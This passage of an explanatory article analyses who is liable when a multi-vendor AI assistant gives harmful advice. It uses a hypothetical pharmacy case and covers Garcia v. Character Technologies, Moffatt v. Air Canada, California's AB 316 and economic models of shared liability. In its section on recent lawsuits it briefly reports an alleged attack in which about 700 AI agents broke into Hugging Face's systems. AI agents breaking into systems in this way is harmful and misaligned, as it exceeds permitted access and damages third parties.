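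California follows the same rule, but it is not entirely clear how the rule applies to AI. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instructions, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), the injured person has to prove that one of the two situations applies. The instructions quote a ruling that the rule protects suppliers whose component "is changed or transformed" when it becomes part of another product. A hosted recogniser runs unchanged on its vendor's computers, so a caller could argue that the protection doesn't apply. California's highest court also hasn't decided whether the protection covers only interchangeable goods, such as sand or standard valves.

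### What the court decided in Garcia

The best-known attempt to apply this rule to AI was a lawsuit over Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

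Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying model while working at Google, which had refused to release an earlier model, LaMDA, on safety grounds. They left in 2021 to start the company. In 2023 Google began supplying it with specialised computing in return for a note that could convert into shares. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

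The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), let the component claim against Google proceed. Judge Anne Conway reasoned in three steps:

1. **Was there a component?** Using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have made Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.
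2. **Did Google substantially participate?** Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" was enough, and contrasted it with an earlier case in which a seat maker had merely designed car seats together with the car company.
3. **Did the integration cause the harm?** Garcia alleged that building a model that imitated a person into the app made it defective and led to her son's death.

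Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and a routine business service doesn't count as substantial help. Garcia relied on Google's internal warnings about LaMDA and on allegations that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that Google denied making any part of the app. Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the order established only that they would support a claim if proven. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

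Strict liability also requires a product, and US courts disagree about whether software is one. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. The ibuprofen caller should therefore complain that D designed an assistant that never confirmed critical remarks. If the caller complained instead that the assistant gave bad advice, D could more easily argue that words and information aren't products. If a court refused to treat the assistant as a product, the caller could still sue for negligence.

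No higher court reviewed the order. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases and that the terms were not immediately available. In February, while lawyers argued over fees, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending.

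### Does Garcia apply to an ordinary sale of model access?

D's relationship with the vendor of language model B is much more distant than Google's alleged relationship with Character Technologies.

| Garcia's allegation about Google | D's ordinary account with B's vendor |
|---|---|
| The app's founders built the underlying model at Google | D's founders have no history with the vendor |
| Google contributed technology to the app's development | The vendor supplies a finished model, which is plainly a component |
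| Google provided computing tailored to the startup | Every customer uses the same interface |
| The app could not have existed without Google | The assistant can't answer without a language model, but D could switch to another |
| Google had studied the dangers of the underlying model | The vendor may know B's general weaknesses but not how D uses it |
| Google had a financial stake in the startup, then licensed its model | The vendor receives fees |

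Law professor Eric Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, that the court's reasoning could make any model maker strictly liable when another company builds on its model. Model makers might then stop offering their models to outside developers, which would leave the market to a few large companies.

Part of the order supports this concern. If supplying something a product can't work without counts as substantial participation, almost every hosted model would qualify. But Conway relied on several allegations together, and her contrast with the car seats suggests that ordinary cooperation isn't enough. The Restatement's comments also describe participation in design, whereas B's vendor only answers requests from software that D designed. So selling access in the ordinary way probably doesn't make B's vendor liable for D's design, though the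 vendor would still be liable if B itself were defective.

### Lawsuits and bills since Garcia

Most of the prominent lawsuits of 2026 don't test this question, because they target companies that made both the model and the product. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the harms those complaints describe. Florida sued in June, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's courts are handling many private lawsuits together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

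A November case is slightly closer to the pharmacy's. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's product liability suit over Google's Gemini on school-issued laptops. The school gave a child access to the product, as the pharmacy gave the caller access to the assistant. Google made the whole AI product, however, so the case may show how courts treat a supplier and a deployer but not how they divide blame among component vendors.

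*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November, concerns OpenAI's own testing. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint centres on a July attack in which about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks court orders, repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

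The suit shows that a state can sue a model developer over the developer's own conduct, even when no integrator or finished product is involved. It would do little to help the pharmacy's caller directly, because even if B's vendor tested its models carelessly, that may not have caused the ibuprofen advice.

Congress could replace some of this state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would protect developers who publish enough about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. In September 2026, senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable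 For Rogue Hacks*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The deployer and its chatbot

A deployer can be liable for what its assistant tells people, even if another company made the software. In the usual example, a small Canadian case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages in February 2024.

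According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

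The pharmacy is in a similar position because callers phone its number and reasonably take the assistant's answers as the pharmacy's own. But the ruling doesn't make a deployer liable for every mistake. The caller would still have to show that the pharmacy was careless, for example because it never tested the assistant with remarks about medicines. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case concerned the price of a ticket, not an injury. The tribunal also didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from a software supplier.

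*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the decision in that case as an incremental development from earlier law on automated tools. In July 2024, a federal court in California went further in *Mobley v. Workday* by allowing a claim against a vendor. The claim was that the company, which sold AI software to screen job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The case concerns employment, so it doesn't settle a claim about medical advice. Still, if the pharmacy hands the whole task of advising callers to D, a caller might use similar reasoning to sue D directly.

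### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all five businesses in the pharmacy case, so D can't avoid liability by arguing that B recommended ibuprofen autonomously.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The caller must still prove a defect or negligence, and defendants can dispute what caused the injury and whether they could have foreseen it. They can also blame each other. D can't argue that the AI itself was responsible, but it can argue that A's vendor supplied a defective recogniser, and A's vendor can answer that D should have confirmed the remark.

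### Who is liable for the ibuprofen advice?

The caller's strongest claim is against D, which designed the complete assistant. D could foresee that a speech recogniser would sometimes miss a word such as "not", and it could have added a question to catch the error. A jury could find that omitting the question was a design defect, negligence or both.

The claim against A's vendor again depends largely on how often A loses negations and what the vendor told D about those errors. If A was sound and the vendor only sold D access to it, the component-parts rule should protect the vendor.

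The vendors of B and C have good defences because their parts worked properly and neither helped D design the assistant. The pharmacy's liability depends mainly on how carefully it chose, tested and supervised the assistant.

Suppose the caller's damages are $240,000 for medical costs and lost income and $60,000 for pain and suffering. A jury finds that D was 50 percent at fault, A's vendor 30 percent and the pharmacy 20 percent. The amount the caller can collect varies by jurisdiction, especially if D has no money.

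| Law that applies | Most the caller can collect from A's vendor | Total the caller can collect if D can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| California, negligence | $258,000 | $270,000 |
| Florida | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Ontario | $300,000 | $300,000 |

In Ontario, the businesses are jointly and severally liable, as they would be under the EU directive. Florida makes each business pay only its own share. California uses joint liability for financial losses but divides pain and suffering by fault, so A's vendor could owe:

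$240,000 + (0.30 × $60,000) = $258,000

California's courts don't divide damages for pain and suffering in this way among companies that are strictly liable for supplying the same defective product. If A was defective, its vendor could owe the caller the full $300,000. A company that pays more than its share can generally seek the excess from the others, subject to their contracts.

These figures are for a caller who was not at fault for taking the tablets. In California and Ontario, the caller's fault would reduce the award, as it could in the EU. In Florida, a caller who was more than 50 percent at fault would usually receive nothing.

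### Why helping an integrator can be risky

The component-parts rule can discourage vendors from helping integrators. Hodgson Russ, a US law firm, advises that companies selling standard components often avoid liability if they stay out of the design of the end product, but risk it if they take a substantial part in that design. A vendor that helps D make the assistant safer could therefore take on liability.

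Suppose D's assistant has a 10 percent chance each year of causing one $300,000 injury, for an expected loss of $30,000 a year. If engineers from component A's vendor helped D redesign the assistant, the chance would fall to 2 percent and the expected loss to $6,000. Suppose also that component A is sound, but a court treats the engineers' help as substantial participation and assigns the vendor half the blame.

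| What A's vendor does | D's expected loss | Vendor's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Helps with the redesign | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The help would prevent $24,000 of expected harm each year but cost the vendor $3,000 in expected liability, almost a third of the $9,125 that D pays for recognition. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI vendors withhold help to avoid liability.

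There is a good case for keeping the rule anyway, because without it a vendor could design most of a dangerous assistant and leave a small integrator to take the blame. The redesign would save D $27,000 a year, so D could also pay for the help and promise to cover the vendor's share of any claim. But if D can't pay, that promise is worth little, and a vendor in a state with joint liability might owe most or all of the loss.

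The rule also allows vendors to give considerable help. A's vendor can publish a safety manual for its recogniser and answer technical questions about it, and neither should count as substantial participation by itself. A vendor that stays silent also takes a risk, because a component can be defective if its supplier fails to give a necessary warning. The vendor takes a greater risk when its engineers help decide which remarks the pharmacy's assistant will confirm, though D may need the most help with that decision.

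## Arguments over who should bear responsibility

In the pharmacy case, the injured caller's strongest claim under both European and North American liability rules is against integrator D. Some argue that the integrator should bear responsibility, while others would place it on the deployer or the upstream vendors. A fourth approach divides it according to what each company did, knew and could control.

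### The integrator, the deployer or the vendors

D chose the parts, and only its software can question the caller before giving advice, so the end-to-end argument also supports holding D responsible. Making one company answer for the whole assistant may improve incentives. When several companies could prevent a harm, each may leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, study when declaring a single person responsible solves this problem. But D can't inspect recogniser A or stop its vendor from replacing it overnight, and D may be much poorer than its suppliers.

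The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it decided how to use the AI. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a brokerage using a generic AI model is far more likely than the model's developer to be able to prevent violations most cheaply. Similarly, the pharmacy decided to let an assistant take calls about medicines, and its pharmacists know which remarks matter. But it probably knows much less about speech recognition than a brokerage knows about securities law, so it may not see the danger. In a theoretical model of AI systems that make false statements, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) found that holding the operator liable can be desirable only if this leads it to monitor the system. The pharmacy would have to check samples of its calls, for example.

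Upstream vendors know their components best and often have the most money. By improving its recogniser once, A's vendor could also reduce missed negations in every assistant that uses it. Fast Company Middle East compares model developers to restaurants' suppliers. If food safety rules bind only the restaurants, suppliers may relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to inspect the food, and the meals may be no safer. This is only a prediction. Rules for vendors also have a drawback. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that interventions become blunter further upstream. For example, an accuracy rule strict enough for pharmacies could raise the price of an assistant that takes pizza orders.

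### Dividing responsibility by contribution and control

Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five student researchers defend dividing responsibility in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026). They examined the EU AI Act and the regulation of online platforms, data protection and UK financial services. Regulators usually hold the company that uses a technology responsible because they assume it understands the risks and can control them. When AI comes from several suppliers, the company that understands the risks may not be the one that can control them.

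Under the paper's proposal, the regulated user, here the pharmacy, would remain primarily responsible because it governs the service in which the AI acts on its behalf. Regulators would also consider each supplier's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". In the pharmacy case, A's vendor would then have to account for a high rate of missed negations that it knew about but had not disclosed.

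Regulators could impose requirements on suppliers indirectly, through their customers' contracts. UK financial firms must ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and allow access to data and premises. This has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. A similar rule for pharmacies could give D a reason to promise notice of model changes and to seek the same promise from A's vendor.

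Regulators could also supervise some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in exercises. A speech recogniser that mishears one caller would fall far below that threshold, so this model suits widespread failures more than individual injuries.

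The paper acknowledges that foreign governments may object to such supervision, that national rules may conflict and that regulators may lack expertise. Its proposal also does not specify how much weight each factor should have, so D would find it hard to predict its share of a loss. Microsoft funded the research.

Tying responsibility to knowledge may also lead companies to prefer ignorance because, as the paper notes, careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it. D, for example, would have a reason not to measure how often A misses a negation. A regulator could reduce this problem by holding D responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed, whether or not D did the testing.

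### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, accident prevention and running the legal system. If any one of several parties could prevent an accident, he argued, the law should hold liable the party that can do so most cheaply, which he called the cheapest cost avoider.

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain why it matters which company the law holds liable. If companies could bargain without cost, the liable company would pay whichever company could prevent the accident most cheaply to prevent it. When bargaining is too expensive, the companies won't make this arrangement, so the law has to choose the right company from the start.

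Suppose a batch of medical calls has a 1 percent chance of causing an injury that costs 10,000, for an expected loss of 100. D can prevent the loss by spending 20 on reading remarks back. A's vendor can prevent it by spending 10 on a slower, more accurate setting, which seems to make the vendor the cheapest cost avoider. But only D can see that the calls are medical. If one batch in five is medical, the vendor would have to use the slower setting on all five to protect one:

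5 × 10 = 50

D can prevent the same loss for 20, so D should be liable. The vendor's cost would fall below D's only if more than half of the batches were medical, as they might be for a recogniser sold specifically for medical speech.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask which party can best compare the costs of accidents and prevention and act on the result. This test also points to D as the responsible party, because the vendor doesn't know which calls are dangerous.

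The answer changes if D can label medical calls at a cost of 1. The vendor can then use the slower setting only for those calls, and prevention costs 11 in total. If D is liable, it can offer the vendor any price between 10 and 19 for the slower setting, and both companies gain.

A small integrator may be unable to negotiate such a deal with a large vendor. The law could instead make the vendor liable for calls labelled as medical and D liable for the rest. D would then spend 1 and the vendor 10, each to avoid an expected liability of 100. But D could also escape liability by labelling every call as medical, which would raise the vendor's costs to 50. The vendor could discourage this by charging extra for labelled calls.

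The main practical objection is that courts rarely know these costs. The method also depends on one company being able to prevent the accident alone. If both companies need to take precautions, making only one liable may leave the other with no reason to act.

### When the liable company can't pay

Liability is a weak deterrent for a company with few assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who faces a liability of $100,000. They will treat it like a liability of $30,000 because they can't pay more. They may therefore take too little care, or take up a risky activity they should avoid.

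Suppose D has assets of only 1,000. It can still cause an injury that costs 10,000, but its own expected loss is:

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

D bears only 10 of the expected loss, and the caller bears the other 90. D therefore won't spend 20 on reading remarks back to save 10, nor will it spend the 11 needed for labels and the slower setting.

One remedy is to make a richer company liable for what D can't pay. If A's vendor has to cover the remaining 90, it has good reason to spend 10 on labelled calls. Without labels, it would spend 50 on protecting every call, even though D could have prevented the loss for 20. The vendor could avoid this waste by supplying D only if D reads remarks back, but it might find it easier to stop serving small integrators.

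| D's situation | Cheapest prevention | Cost | A rule that would lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay, can't label medical calls | D reads remarks back | 20 | D is liable |
| Can pay, can label medical calls | A's vendor uses the slower setting | 11 | D is liable, if the companies can bargain; otherwise the vendor is liable for labelled calls |
| Can't pay, can label medical calls | A's vendor uses the slower setting | 11 | The vendor is liable for labelled calls |
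| Can't pay, can't label medical calls | D reads remarks back | 20 | D is liable and must buy insurance from an insurer that checks its precautions |

### Compulsory insurance

A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the buyer would never have had to bear. If the law requires D to buy insurance, the injured caller is more likely to receive the full amount.

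The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell if D reads remarks back. If it can, and charges D 100 without a read-back and almost nothing with one, D can save nearly 100 by spending 20. If it can't, D pays the same premium either way and has no financial reason to read remarks back.

Compulsory insurance can make some companies less careful. An uninsured integrator with assets of 5,000 and an expected loss of 50 would spend 20 on prevention. With full insurance at a flat premium, it wouldn't spend the 20, because the insurer would cover any loss and the premium would stay the same.

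*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares insurance with a rule that bars companies whose assets are too low. An asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentives of companies that meet it, so it can work better than insurance when insurers can't observe how much care a company takes. But it excludes some companies whose services are worth more than the harm they are likely to cause. If the minimum were 2,000, D would have to close even if it could afford a premium of 100.

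Insurance seems better suited to the pharmacy's assistant, because an insurer could phone it, mention a medicine and check whether it reads the remark back. The insurer would find it harder to judge how carefully D's staff investigate complaints. It would need to repeat its calls after a component changed.

### Why sharing one loss can weaken care

Dividing the loss among the companies can leave each with too little reason to prevent it, even if the division seems fair. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström identified the underlying problem in teams whose members share what they produce. He showed that it can be solved if the members' total pay doesn't have to equal the value of what the team produces.

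Suppose A's vendor and D can each reduce an expected loss of 100 by 30, at a cost of 20. Both should act, because the combined cost of losses and precautions would fall from 100 to 80. If they split the loss equally, each would save only 15 by spending 20, so neither would act. A company needs to bear more than two-thirds of the loss before acting pays:

20 ÷ 30 = 2/3

Two companies can't both bear more than two-thirds of the same loss. Unequal shares could persuade one of them to act, but not both.

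*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains the general proof. If nobody can observe who slacked, any drop in output must cut every member's pay by enough to deter that member from slacking. The cuts would have to add up to more than the lost output, which is impossible when the members share exactly what they produce.

The law could solve the problem by making each company pay the full loss, one to the caller and the other to the state. Each company would then save 30 by spending 20. But every additional vendor would add another full payment, and the threat of such penalties might drive suppliers out of medical services.

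Holmström's result applies when team members care only about their average gains and losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that if members dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them for a poor result can sometimes produce the right effort without extra payments. A court would struggle to justify a rule that spared one company regardless of its conduct.

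Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that splitting losses in fixed shares under strict liability weakens each company's incentive to take care, but that a negligence rule can avoid this if courts set the right standard, because a company that alone fails to meet it pays the whole loss. A log that shows which company failed to take a precaution could therefore improve incentives more than carefully chosen percentages.

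But under a pure negligence rule, the caller receives nothing if both companies were careful. The law could instead make D pay the caller in every case and let D recover the full amount from A's vendor if only the vendor was careless. In the example, both companies would then have reason to spend the 20. This would work only if D could pay, carelessness could be proved from the logs, and no contract capped D's recovery at a small fraction of the loss.

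### Stopping the harm as well as paying for it

An injured caller may also want someone to fix the assistant before it harms anyone else. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses to harm in AI supply chains:

- Recourse stops the harm.
- Repair corrects it.
- Reparation compensates for it.
- Prevention reduces the risk before harm occurs.

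Different companies may be best placed to provide different remedies. After the ibuprofen call, the pharmacy could immediately stop the assistant from discussing medicines, but only A's vendor could correct its recogniser. D could pay compensation and add a read-back.

The paper's main example is an invented hospital system. A voice-to-text vendor releases an update that improves overall accuracy but makes more errors when doctors with some accents say certain medical terms. The text enters patients' records, which another company's software uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The estimates get worse, doctors respond less to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis software. Its maker loses business and may not know that the voice-to-text vendor exists.

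Hopkins and colleagues compare how this might differ between markets. If one company controls the whole chain, it can trace and repair the fault more easily, but outsiders have less power to make it admit the error. If many independent companies compete, a hospital can switch to another sepsis product, but the new one may depend on the same faulty transcripts. The analysis draws on published research and company information, not interviews or fieldwork, so it shows how such problems could arise but not how common they are.

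### Disclosure, testing and a single contact

Vendors could publish the assumptions their components depend on, which assume-guarantee reasoning requires. This would help D and A's vendor work out who can prevent an error most cheaply. Reed and the student researchers suggest that regulators publish guidance on what customers should ask their suppliers. Suppliers wouldn't have to answer, but refusing would become harder. However, vendors might list unrealistic conditions to shift blame, for example by telling D to verify every important word.

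A regulator could also require a test of the complete assistant before release. Shavell notes that direct safety rules can work even for a company too poor to be deterred by liability, if it must comply before it starts operating. But the rules are only as good as the regulator's choice of precautions, and the company doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains. Reed and the student researchers also warn that detailed process rules can become a box-ticking exercise. A useful test for the pharmacy would therefore specify the result, such as how often the assistant recommends a medicine that an elderly caller, speaking over an ordinary phone line, has just ruled out.

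Finally, the law could give the injured person one named contact. Hopkins and colleagues warn that people may be passed from one support channel to another without getting help. The pharmacy is the obvious contact because it is the only company the caller knows. Its staff could preserve the recording, explain what happened and pass the claim to D, even if another company eventually paid.

But a contact with no power over the other companies would be just another support channel. The pharmacy would need D to commit to answering its questions by a fixed deadline, and D would need the same commitment from its vendors. A small pharmacy might also fear that accepting the role would look like admitting fault, so the law should state that being the contact doesn't make it liable.
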